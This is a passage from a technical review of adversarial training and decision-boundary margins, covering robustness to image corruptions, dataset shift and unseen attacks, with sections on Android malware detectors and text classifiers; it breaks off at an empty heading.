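Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9. Accuracy improved on images with noise, some kinds of blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, and barely changed on images with motion blur or defocus blur. It fell on brightened images because the adversarially trained network had lower clean accuracy to begin with; brightening lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss on foggy images, since fog lowered that network's accuracy by about 15 points and the ordinary network's by about 6.

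Whether the network improved overall depends on which score is used. Mean corruption error divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's, then averages the ratios. By this measure, the adversarially trained network is 8% worse. Its error rate rose from 10% to 27% in fog, a ratio of 2.7, and fell from 32% to 17% in shot noise, a ratio of 0.5.

Most of this pattern fits Yin and colleagues' frequency explanation that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse content. The explanation covers many kinds of blur as well as noise, because blur also removes or alters fine detail.

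The low-pass network's results support this explanation. Even without adversarial training, it also did better than the ordinary network in noise and blur, and worse in fog and low contrast. A network with the opposite filter, which removes coarse content, lost only 2 points in fog but 9 in glass blur.

These results weaken the argument that larger margins cause the accuracy gains on noisy and blurred images. Yin and colleagues do not expect a network to resist attacks just because it ignores fine detail, yet the low-pass network gained more on average than the adversarially trained one. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still helped substantially against common perturbations.

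Frequency does not explain everything, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog made accuracy in fog worse. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse content, because coarse content makes up most of a natural image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that ignoring fine detail considerably reduces accuracy on clean images. AutoAugment improved accuracy on clean images, in noise and in fog, so a model can handle noise well without having poor accuracy in fog.

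### A smaller epsilon

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) argues that earlier researchers underestimated adversarial training because they tested models trained to resist attacks that were much too large. A ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 had 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images. With L-infinity adversarial training, accuracy was 82.7% when epsilon, the maximum change to any pixel value, was 1/255, but only 73.8% when it was 8/255.

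The l2 results show how the effect varies with the type of corruption. All figures are in per cent.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
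| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Average accuracy on corrupted images was highest at an epsilon of 0.1. It exceeded that of ordinary training even though clean accuracy was lower (93.6% compared with 95.1%), so higher clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement. At larger values of epsilon, the loss of clean accuracy began to outweigh the benefit. Accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions fell at every epsilon, so a small epsilon limits this harm without removing it.

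The corruptions are far larger than the attacks used in training. Fog changes a CIFAR-10 image by an average l2 distance of 2.8 at the lowest severity and 10.2 at the highest, or 28 to 102 times the best epsilon. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the mechanism resembles the one linking margins to random noise, where moving the nearest errors farther away also makes typical errors rarer. This may be right for noise, but it can't explain the accuracy lost on fog.

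They chose epsilon using results on the test corruptions, which could make adversarial training look better than it is. But when they chose it using four other corruptions, they got the same values on CIFAR-10. The gain also held on a larger network, WRN-28-10, where l-infinity training raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%.

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training at 8/255 improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but Kireev and colleagues found a slight loss, which they attribute to differences in the network and training settings. The effect at 8/255 is evidently small enough that such choices can determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

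### Perceptual distances

An l2 distance is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms a classifier. At the highest severity, brightening changes a CIFAR-10 image by 13.0 and fog changes it by 10.2, but fog causes many more errors. Kireev and colleagues therefore also tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the values that a network computes for two images in its inner layers:

d(x, x′)² = Σ over layers l of αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

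Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and αₗ is that layer's weight. By this distance, the fog is more than twice as large a change as the brightening (0.33 compared with 0.13).

Attacking within a limit on LPIPS is slow, because every step has to keep the altered image's features within the limit. The method of Kireev and colleagues, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), drops the requirement that an actual image must produce the altered features:

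1. Compute how the loss changes with the input and with the outputs of several inner layers.
2. Add a small change to each of them, in the direction that raises the loss and with a separate size limit for each layer.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the result.

On the ResNet-18, RLAT reached 84.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 83.4% for l2 adversarial training. The difference is several times the 0.2-point standard deviation between RLAT runs. RLAT's perceptual distance did not fix the main weakness, which is low accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, where RLAT still scored only 76.7% and 62.6%.

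Data augmentation raised accuracy on corrupted images more than adversarial training did. AugMix, which trains on blends of transformed images, reached 88.6% with a term that rewards consistent predictions, and adding RLAT raised this to 89.6%. Adversarial training can therefore slightly improve a good augmentation method.

The gains were also much smaller on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on corrupted images, l-infinity adversarial training 47.7%, l2 adversarial training 48.4% and RLAT 48.8%. Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images gave 55.2%. This comparison is not quite fair, because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

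### Recent results at the usual epsilon

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared seven adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, with three runs of each on the same network, a WRN-34-10. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives results, in per cent, for four of the methods with basic data augmentation. EV-AT, the paper's own method, trains the network to give similar evidence for each class before and after an attack.

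| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 76.10 | 51.63 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 75.88 | 52.92 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.89 | 76.57 | 55.85 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 79.91 | 55.38 |

The closest available baselines for these corruption figures are ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 networks, which scored 75.6% in tests by Kireev and colleagues and 77.3% in tests by Yin and colleagues, who used a slightly different set of corruptions. Standard adversarial training and TRADES therefore give about the same accuracy on corrupted images as ordinary training, but their accuracy on clean images is about ten points lower. EV-AT appears to be a few points better than ordinary training on corrupted images.

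For all seven methods, accuracy on corrupted images was between 8 and 9.5 points below clean accuracy, while robust accuracy varied from 50.4% to 56.2%. The method with the highest robust accuracy beat standard adversarial training by 4.6 points on that measure but by only 0.6 points in accuracy on corrupted images. Among adversarially trained models, clean accuracy therefore seems to predict accuracy on corrupted images better than robust accuracy does.

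### Natural shifts on ImageNet

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that most methods for improving robustness had no benefit on natural shifts. On new photographs, the models' accuracy was about what we would expect from their clean accuracy, as the sceptics predicted. Some adversarially trained models had positive effective robustness on one set of video frames, meaning they were more accurate than expected from their clean accuracy, but the fitted curve used to calculate the expected accuracy was also least reliable on that set.

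Adversarial training looked better on two video sets where models were scored on their worst result among several neighbouring frames. This is the natural test most similar to an attack, which also seeks the worst result among small changes. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between frames but were still less accurate than ordinary ones.

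More training data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. Among models with clean accuracy above 76%, the largest gain in effective robustness on new photographs that Taori and colleagues highlight was 2.1 points. A model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

Adversarial training with a small epsilon made little difference when Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet models on two shifted datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ordinary, l-infinity and l2 training all scored 33.2%, and RLAT scored 33.1%. On ImageNet-A, ordinary training scored 5.9% and the three adversarial methods scored between 5.0% and 6.3%. They had chosen epsilon for accuracy on corrupted images, so another value might have done slightly better on these datasets.

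### Boundary thickness

The studies so far test adversarial training rather than margins. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, looked for a property of the decision boundary itself that goes with accuracy on shifted data. They measure its thickness as follows:

thickness = average over pairs (x, x′) of ‖x − x′‖ · (share of the line from x to x′ where α < g < β)

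Here x is a training image, x′ is an attacked version that the classifier assigns to another class, and g is the predicted probability of the original class minus that of the new one. With the paper's usual settings of α = 0 and β = 0.75, thickness is the distance over which g rises from 0 to 0.75.

In the linear example with weights (3, −1), the lead reaches 0.75 when the score is 1.95, so the thickness is 1.95/√10, or 0.62. Multiplying the weights by 10 reduces the thickness to 0.062 but leaves the l2 margin of the input (1, 1) at 0.63. This is because thickness depends on how gradually the classifier becomes confident, while the margin depends only on where the boundary lies. Thickness equals the margin if β is 1, x′ is the nearest boundary point, and the smallest value is used instead of the average.

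Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, with weight decay, and with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Decision boundary thickness and accuracy on corrupted images were both lowest without weight decay and highest with mixup. They also designed noisy mixup, which additionally blends images with pure noise and assigns the noise to an extra class. It thickened the boundary further and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points, and clean accuracy fell by 6.1 points.

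These experiments show a correlation between boundary thickness and accuracy on shifted data, because every change that thickened the boundary also changed something else about training. Noisy mixup exposes the network to noise, and three of the 15 test corruptions are noise. Weight decay can raise clean accuracy, which could explain part of the difference on corrupted images. In a related experiment, networks scored 94.3% with weight decay and 91.8% without it. Yang and colleagues also prove that the ideal solution to mixup training maximises thickness in the worst case over α and β. The theorem gives a reason why mixup thickens boundaries, but it is not evidence that thickness improves accuracy under shift.

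### The missing test of margin terms

None of these studies tests whether adding a term that directly enlarges the margin, as MMA and DyART do, changes accuracy on shifted data when the rest of training is held fixed, though two comparisons come close.

TRADES is a margin regulariser in the broad sense. Sournac and colleagues compared it with standard adversarial training under four kinds of data augmentation. On corrupted images, TRADES was 1.7 points better with cutout and 3.9 points better with AutoAugment, both clearly more than the variation between runs. It was 0.2 points worse with basic augmentation and 0.4 points better with AugMix, differences small enough to be chance. TRADES also trains on clean images, which may explain the two clear gains just as well as its penalty does.

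In the other comparison, Kireev and colleagues added one term to ordinary training, a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which should enlarge margins if the boundary does not curve too sharply. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 74.6% to 78.3%, less than half the gain from l2 adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 67.6% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 88.5% to 83.1% on images with fog and from 76.4% to 68.1% on low-contrast images. The penalty thus had the same strengths and weaknesses as adversarial training, though they do not report how much it enlarged the margins.

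## Whether robustness to attack persists on shifted data and against unseen attacks

Adversarially trained classifiers become much easier to attack when the data shift or when the attacker makes a kind of change absent from training. Li and colleagues tested 706 models and found that robust accuracy fell on average by 18 to 27 percentage points on shifted data and by 18 to 42 points against unseen attacks. Two methods that enlarge margins, MMA and hypersphere embedding, did far better than expected against unseen attacks, but it is unclear how much of this gain is real. Neither did noticeably better than expected on shifted data.

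### How the benchmark works

Of the models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks (epsilon 8/255), 239 on CIFAR-10 against l2 attacks (epsilon 0.5) and 56 on ImageNet against l-infinity attacks (epsilon 4/255). The other 15 were trained on CIFAR-10 against other kinds of attack or for robustness to corruptions.

The benchmark's 23 dataset shifts are the 15 corruptions, four new or restyled test sets for CIFAR-10, and four for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 sets are two re-collections of the original, a set of downsized ImageNet photographs, and a set of downsized paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A model's score on shifted data is the mean of two averages, one over the corruptions and one over the four other sets for its dataset. Each of those four sets counts for an eighth of the score, and each corruption type for a thirtieth.

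The unseen attacks work on the ordinary test images. For models trained against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, they are:

| Attack | What it changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger l-infinity attack | Every pixel value | 12/255 instead of 8/255 |
| l2 attack | Pixel values, within a total length | 0.5 |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels | 0.05 |
| ReColor | The colours | 0.06 |
| PPGD | Anything, within a perceptual distance | 0.5 |
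| LPA | Anything, within a perceptual distance | 0.5 |

The last two attacks come from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) and limit the attacker by the perceptual distance LPIPS. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) runs both at 20 limits up to 0.5, so the benchmark's single limit is the largest in that range.

Testing one model on shifted data takes 79 separate evaluations, which would be too slow with AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster. On the public RobustBench models, the two attacks' results differed by 0.16 points on average. On shifted data, robust accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher under MM5 than under AutoAttack for the ten models compared. MM5 overestimated robustness for only two models, those trained with MMA and DyART, so they tested these with a stronger version of the attack, MM+, whose results were close to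 AutoAttack's.

### How much robustness the models lose

The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Shifted data | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27 | 22 |

The l2 models faced much larger attacks, so the 42-point fall does not show that l2 training generalises worse. One was an l-infinity attack at 8/255, which can change a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of up to 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74, about 3.5 times the models' training epsilon. Another was an l2 attack at twice the training epsilon, whereas the larger l-infinity attack on the l-infinity models used only 1.5 times theirs.

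The losses also vary a lot between shifts. For the l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on the restyled images, 32 on low-contrast images and 30 in fog, but by only 8 to 12 points under the three kinds of noise. Fog and low contrast also lower these models' accuracy when there is no attacker.

Models with higher robust accuracy lose more points of it on shifted data. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, a loss of 26 points, while a network trained with a fast one-step attack fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. However, the stronger model kept a larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%. Against unseen attacks, the weaker model kept the larger share, 57% compared with 51%.

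Accuracy on shifted data does not make a model robust to attack. The models built to handle corruptions classified about 80% or more of the shifted images correctly, but almost none under attack. Across the CIFAR-10 models, Li and colleagues found no clear relationship between clean accuracy and robust accuracy on shifted data, partly because their collection includes many accurate models with poor robustness.

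### The linear trend

Robust accuracy on ordinary test images does predict robust accuracy on shifted ones. For the l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, the fitted lines are

new and restyled test sets: 0.64 × R − 6.30

corruptions: 0.79 × R − 4.16

where R is robust accuracy on the ordinary test set, in per cent. At R = 50, the lines predict 25.7% and 35.3%. Raising R by ten points adds 6.4 points on the new test sets and 7.9 on corrupted images. Some other slopes are far lower. On ImageNet in fog, ten more points of ordinary robust accuracy bring only about one more point.

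Li and colleagues estimate upper limits for existing methods by extending the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on ordinary images (R = 100), assuming the trend continues. The predicted limits are 57.7% and 74.8%, or 66% on average. The corresponding figures are 71% for l2 training and 43% for ImageNet. For unseen attacks, the limits are 52%, 35% and 52%, in the order of the table above.

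That assumption is weak this far from the data. At low values, the first line predicts negative accuracy when R is below about 10. At the top, it has to extend 29 points from the best model in the benchmark to a perfect score, and the shape of the curve matters a great deal over that distance. Earlier research on clean accuracy transformed the figures before fitting a line, but Li and colleagues used the raw percentages.

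For the two CIFAR-10 models compared above, a straight line through the raw figures gives 58% on shifted data at R = 90 and 65% at R = 100. A straight line through the log-odds of the same figures gives 68% at R = 90 and must reach 100% at R = 100, because perfect accuracy has infinite log-odds. Between the two models, the range the data cover, the curves are never much more than one point apart.

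The correlation also depends on which models are included. Li and colleagues trained more than 500 of the 706 models themselves, using PGD training, TRADES and a variant of each. When they removed the weaker models, the correlation dropped considerably for noise, fog, contrast and restyled images. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to what more of the same training would achieve, but it does not limit what a different method could do.

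When extra training data raise a model's robust accuracy, its robustness to shifted data and unseen attacks mostly rises by about as much as the trends predict. Adding generated images raised a large WideResNet's robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2%. Its robust accuracy also rose from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted data and from 29.4% to 33.7% against unseen attacks, both close to the predicted gains for a nine-point improvement.

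The trend for unseen attacks is an average, and ordinary robust accuracy predicts robustness to some of these attacks far better than to others. In the l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, it explains 98% of the variation between models under the larger l-infinity attack, 83% under ReColor and 74% under the l2 attack, but only 29% under PPGD, 10% under StAdv and 2% under LPA.

### MMA, DyART and HAT

Li and colleagues apply the idea of effective robustness to robust accuracy to find methods that beat the trend. The table compares two methods with PGD-trained networks of similar ordinary robustness. Figures are percentages, with the excess over the trend's prediction in brackets.

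| Training | Robust accuracy | On shifted data | Against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 41.86 | 24.65 (+0.02) | 35.12 (+10.74) |
| PGD training | 38.98 | 22.18 (−0.39) | 21.77 (−1.27) |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.84 | 32.45 (−0.72) | 46.20 (+16.22) |
| PGD training, early stopping | 53.52 | 32.07 (−0.88) | 27.89 (−1.94) |

MMA's result fits the argument against training at a single epsilon, because a model trained at more than one might be more robust to unseen attacks. But the l2 version of MMA shows no such advantage. An MMA network with 66.1% robust accuracy against l2 attacks had 16.5% accuracy against unseen attacks, while an early-stopped adversarially trained network with 67.7% had 18.6%. If larger margins generally protected against unseen attacks, the l2 model should have benefited too.

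DyART's results are closer to the trend. Its model, trained with generated images, had 64.7% robust accuracy on ordinary images, 39.6% on shifted data and 37.0% against unseen attacks. The TRADES-trained network of the same architecture by Wang, Pang and colleagues had 67.3% on ordinary images, 42.3% on shifted data (2.7 points higher than DyART) and 35.2% against unseen attacks (1.8 points lower).

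On shifted data, DyART is about 1.4 points below the value the lines predict, and the TRADES model is about 0.6 points below. For unseen attacks, the excesses in the table imply a trend of about 0.47 × R + 4.8. DyART is about two points above this trend, and the TRADES model is one point below it. MART is about one point above it without a term for distance to the boundary, so DyART's excess is not unusual. The DyART and TRADES models also differ in training data and training length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the margin objective.

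The most striking failure was a model trained with HAT, a method that tries to reduce excessive margins. Under Gaussian noise it lost 46 points of robust accuracy, leaving about 15%, while the average loss was 9 points. It also lost 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. Together, these three losses exceed the averages by 98 points, which lowers the model's score on shifted data by about 98/30, or 3.3 points. That accounts for its whole shortfall against the trend. The model dropped from 22nd place on ordinary images to 57th overall.

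HAT's objective is probably not the cause. Three other public HAT models, including a smaller one also trained with generated images, did not have the problem. The same collapse occurred consistently in models trained with AutoAugment and one other augmentation method, neither of which aims to shrink margins. Li and colleagues suspect that an image transformation used by both methods caused the collapse in those models.

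### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, change the last layer of an adversarially trained network. Normally, the logit for class k is the product of the image's feature vector z and the class's weight vector W:

logit = ‖W‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Hypersphere embedding divides both vectors by their lengths, so the logit is just cos θ and lies between −1 and 1. The training loss then uses

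s · (cos θ − m) for the true class, and s · cos θ for the others

with a scale s of 15 and an angular margin m of 0.2. Suppose the cosine is 0.7 for the true class and 0.6 for one rival. Without the margin, the true class leads by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the loss with two classes is 0.20. With the margin, it trails by 1.5, and the loss is 1.70. Training therefore continues to separate the classes until the true cosine leads comfortably by more than 0.2.

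The angular margin applies to last-layer features, so it does not guarantee a larger margin in input space. It also contributes little to the reported gain. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD as Pang and colleagues add each part to PGD training.

| Change to PGD training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.97 |
| Feature vectors of equal length | 54.46 |
| Weight vectors of equal length | 53.93 |
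| Both | 58.95 |
| Both, with the angular margin | 59.36 |

Fixing both lengths accounts for 5.0 of the 5.4 points. The margin contributes more with TRADES, where accuracy was 56.5% without hypersphere embedding, 60.4% with it but no angular margin, and 62.0% with a margin of 0.2. A margin of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 56.3% and clean accuracy from 82.5% to 74.7%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) later proposed two more angle-based terms, on the grounds that existing adversarial training methods did not use angular information.

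Pang and colleagues argue that fixed lengths also improve the attack used in training. If the last layer has no bias term, changing the length of the feature vector cannot change the prediction, so any part of an attack step that only changes the length is wasted. On an ordinarily trained network, accuracy under a two-step PGD attack was 50.4%, and it fell to 33.8% when the features were normalised during the attack. A network trained with hypersphere embedding and three PGD steps was more robust than one trained with seven steps and no embedding.

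But most of the apparent gain disappeared under a better attack. At test time, the logits are plain cosines, so with ten classes the true class's probability cannot exceed 45%. As with GAIRAT, logits this close together can keep a cross-entropy attack from concentrating on the easiest wrong class. When Pang and colleagues attacked the training loss, which includes the scale and the margin, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.4% to 55.3%, and the advantage over plain PGD training shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3.

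In the benchmark, hypersphere embedding was only 0.3 points more robust than early-stopped PGD training on ordinary images and 0.4 points on shifted data, but 18.3 points more robust against unseen attacks. This lead moved the hypersphere embedding model from 70th place on ordinary images to third place overall.

### Whether gradient masking could explain the gains

The excess is so large that it has to come mostly from a few attacks. Ordinary robust accuracy predicts results on the larger l-infinity attack almost perfectly and on the l2 attack fairly well, so large deviations from the prediction are unlikely there. If the whole excess came from the other four attacks, hypersphere embedding would have to beat its prediction on them by an average of 24 points, and MMA by 16. The benchmark's comparison with AutoAttack cannot check the results on these four, because AutoAttack covers only norm-bounded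 changes.

Small logits are an obvious possible explanation for hypersphere embedding's results, but they do not affect every attack. PPGD and LPA both maximise the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, which avoids the problem with cross-entropy. PPGD also divides the gradient at each step by a measure of the gradient's size. Multiplying all the logits by 15 multiplies both the gradient and this measure by 15, so the step stays the same.

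LPA is more exposed, because it maximises

(highest wrong logit − true logit) − λ · max(0, distance − ε)

With hypersphere embedding, the first part cannot exceed 2, whereas an ordinary network's logits are unbounded. The same λ therefore gives the penalty more relative weight, which could push the attack back too far when it crosses the perceptual limit. Laidlaw and colleagues adjust λ during the attack, which should reduce this effect, and the penalty is zero inside the limit. The scale of the logits may therefore explain part of the gain, but it does not obviously explain all of it.

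MMA may have a different problem, which is imbalanced gradients. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, point out that an attack on the logit margin follows the sum of two gradients, one that lowers the true logit and one that raises the highest wrong logit. When the two conflict, the larger one sets the direction, even if following it never causes an error. For example, the attack may move an input to the right because that lowers the true logit quickly at first, but the logit may then stop falling, when moving left would have raised a wrong logit enough to cause an error.

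The attack by Ma and colleagues follows only one of the two gradients for the first 20 steps, switching between them from one restart to the next, and then attacks the full logit margin for 80 steps. It lowered the robust accuracy of six of the 17 methods, including MMA, by more than two points compared with the best earlier single untargeted attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that MMA pushes back the nearest boundary until all the wrong classes are about equally far away, which makes their logits similar and leaves the attack little to follow. Label smoothing, which trains a network to treat all wrong classes alike, had a similar effect in their tests. It appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but under their attack accuracy was 44.5% with smoothing and 44.7% without it.

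The table gives their results at 8/255, in per cent, for the two methods and two comparisons. The first attack is untargeted and uses the logit margin as its loss, as PPGD and LPA do. The second is their strongest combination of attacks.

| Training | Logit-margin attack | Combined attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 48.10 | 41.34 | 6.76 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.05 | 51.06 | 1.99 |
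| PGD training | 51.49 | 44.45 | 7.04 |
| TRADES | 55.07 | 52.51 | 2.56 |

A simple logit-margin attack therefore overestimates the robustness of both MMA and plain PGD training by nearly seven points, so an error of this size in the perceptual attacks would not by itself put MMA far ahead. Hypersphere embedding performs well in this test, which is evidence against severe gradient masking under l-infinity attacks. Pang and colleagues also found that hypersphere embedding did no worse than plain PGD training under three attacks that estimate gradients from queries.

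None of these checks covers changes in colour, pixel position or perceptual distance, where the unexplained gains probably lie. Li and colleagues say their analysis does not investigate individual methods in detail. A direct test would repeat the four attacks with rescaled logits, target each wrong class in turn and add a search that needs no gradients. Until someone reports such a test, the results for MMA and hypersphere embedding are promising but uncertain. An 18-point gain against unseen attacks is especially suspect when the same method gains almost nothing under the best-tested attacks.

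### Other defences against unseen attacks

Even a real gain of this kind would leave a model vulnerable to an attacker who can choose the attack. The benchmark averages over the six attacks, while Laidlaw and colleagues count an image as safe only if every attack in a set fails on it. They tested five attacks (l-infinity, l2, spatial, colour and JPEG-based) on 100 ImageNet classes. By this measure, accuracy was 0.5% after l-infinity adversarial training and 12.3% after l2 training.

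The proposed remedy, perceptual adversarial training, trains on a faster version of LPA. It reached 32.5% on the same test without training on any of the five attacks. This supports the view that the choice of training attack matters more than the loss function, at least for this kind of generalisation. Its models are hard to compare fairly with others in the benchmark, because two of the benchmark's six unseen attacks use the same perceptual distance as the training.

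Variation regularisation, a penalty designed for unseen attacks, is a closer alternative to margin terms. In the benchmark, adding it to l-infinity training raised accuracy against unseen attacks to 34.7%, 6.6 points above the trend, and results on shifted data were 1.5 points above the trend. But clean accuracy was only 72.7%, compared with 86.5% for the PGD-trained network that Li and colleagues used for comparison. Adaptive smoothing, which combines a robust network with a second network, was 9.4 points above the trend for unseen attacks and kept 95.2% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy on shifted data was a point below the trend.

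*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the benchmark to compare distillation methods, which train a smaller "student" network to copy a robust "teacher". Its method, SAAD, was substantially more robust than the others on the benchmark's shifted data and unseen attacks. This suggests that training can still improve both kinds of robustness, but since the comparison is between distillation methods, it neither confirms nor contradicts the large gains of MMA and hypersphere embedding.

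## Whether the findings hold for malware and text classifiers

Adversarial training also protects malware detectors, including on malware from later years, but only against the kinds of modification used in training. For text classifiers, a common form of adversarial training raised performance on shifted data by about one point on average. Researchers have rarely tested margin terms separately in either field. Classifiers that screen prompts to language models lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar data, and it is unclear whether adversarial training would reduce that drop.

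### When a small change matches no real input

Any small change to an image's pixels gives another image, but a small change to a program or sentence may not give a valid one. Detectors for Android malware usually represent an app as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the "inverse mapping problem", in which a change to the feature list may correspond to no working program. An attacker can add a feature by adding code that contains it, but removing one may break the malware.

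Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 2 and flags every app that scores above zero. Permission to send text messages adds 3 to the score, and adding any one of many absent features would subtract 0.6. The margin is one changed feature, because removing the permission lowers the score to −1. But if the malware makes its money by sending text messages, the attacker has to keep the permission and add four of the absent features to bring the score below zero. A single piece of added code can contain all four, so the number of changed features doesn't measure the attacker's effort.

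Text classifiers turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers often measure attacks in that space. Suppose the word "good" has the embedding (1, 1), and the only replacement that preserves a review's meaning is "fine", at (0.2, 1). Two classifiers call the review favourable if the score is positive:

| Score | l2 margin at "good" | Score for "good" | Score for "fine" |
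|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 0.63 | 2 | −0.4 |
| x₂ − 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first classifier has twice the margin of the second, but only the second classifies the reworded review correctly. The first classifier's nearest boundary point is (0.4, 1.2), which isn't the embedding of any word. The replacement word's embedding is 0.8 away, outside the margin. An attacker can also replace several words, and four replacements of this size together move the review by an l2 distance of 1.6.

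### Android malware from later years

Drift in malware is partly deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their products to public detection tools.

McFadden and colleagues tested drift and evasion together on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained seven detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and attacked them with malware from later years. The attacks could only add code taken from harmless apps, which preserves the malware's behaviour. An attack's success rate is the share of malware that escapes detection after modification, among samples that all seven detectors caught beforehand.

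Undefended detectors became easier to evade as they aged. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts evaded detection with 70.0% of malware from the training year, 78.7% from the following year, and 95.4% from three years after training. The detectors could catch every sample before it was modified, so the rise does not come from malware they would have missed anyway.

McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current detector, added the successful samples to the training data and retrained. They compared a greedy attack, which always picks the most helpful modification, with one that learns by trial and error and so produces more varied samples. They then used both attacks against the finished detectors, with full access to them, on malware from the two years after training.

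| Attack used in training | Success of learned attack | Success of greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |

As with images, robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack used in training. Training on the learned attack protected better against the greedy attack than training on the greedy attack did.

This robustness did not extend far beyond the modifications used in training. When the defender trained with half of the available modifications, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using the same half and 91.3% of the time using the full set. This loss of robustness is much larger than the average loss unseen attacks caused for image classifiers.

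### Retraining as malware drifts

Adversarial training did little for ordinary accuracy over time. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adversarial training with the learned attack lowered the average F1 in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. Over the three-year evaluation, it raised the average from 26.7 to 29.5 and improved four of the seven detectors.

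*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) compared adversarial training with regular retraining as a remedy for drift. McFadden and colleagues found that retraining with 400 newly labelled apps a month was far better.

| Method | F1 over time | Attack success over time |
|---|---|---|
| No defence or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
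| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, with attacked samples in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updating a hardened detector on ordinary samples gradually undid its robustness, but adding attacked samples to each update largely prevented this. The success rates in this table underestimate what a determined attacker could do, because the attackers kept the strategies they had learned at the start. Against adversarially trained detectors that were not updated, these fixed strategies succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the learned attack in the earlier test.

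### The nearest thing to a margin test

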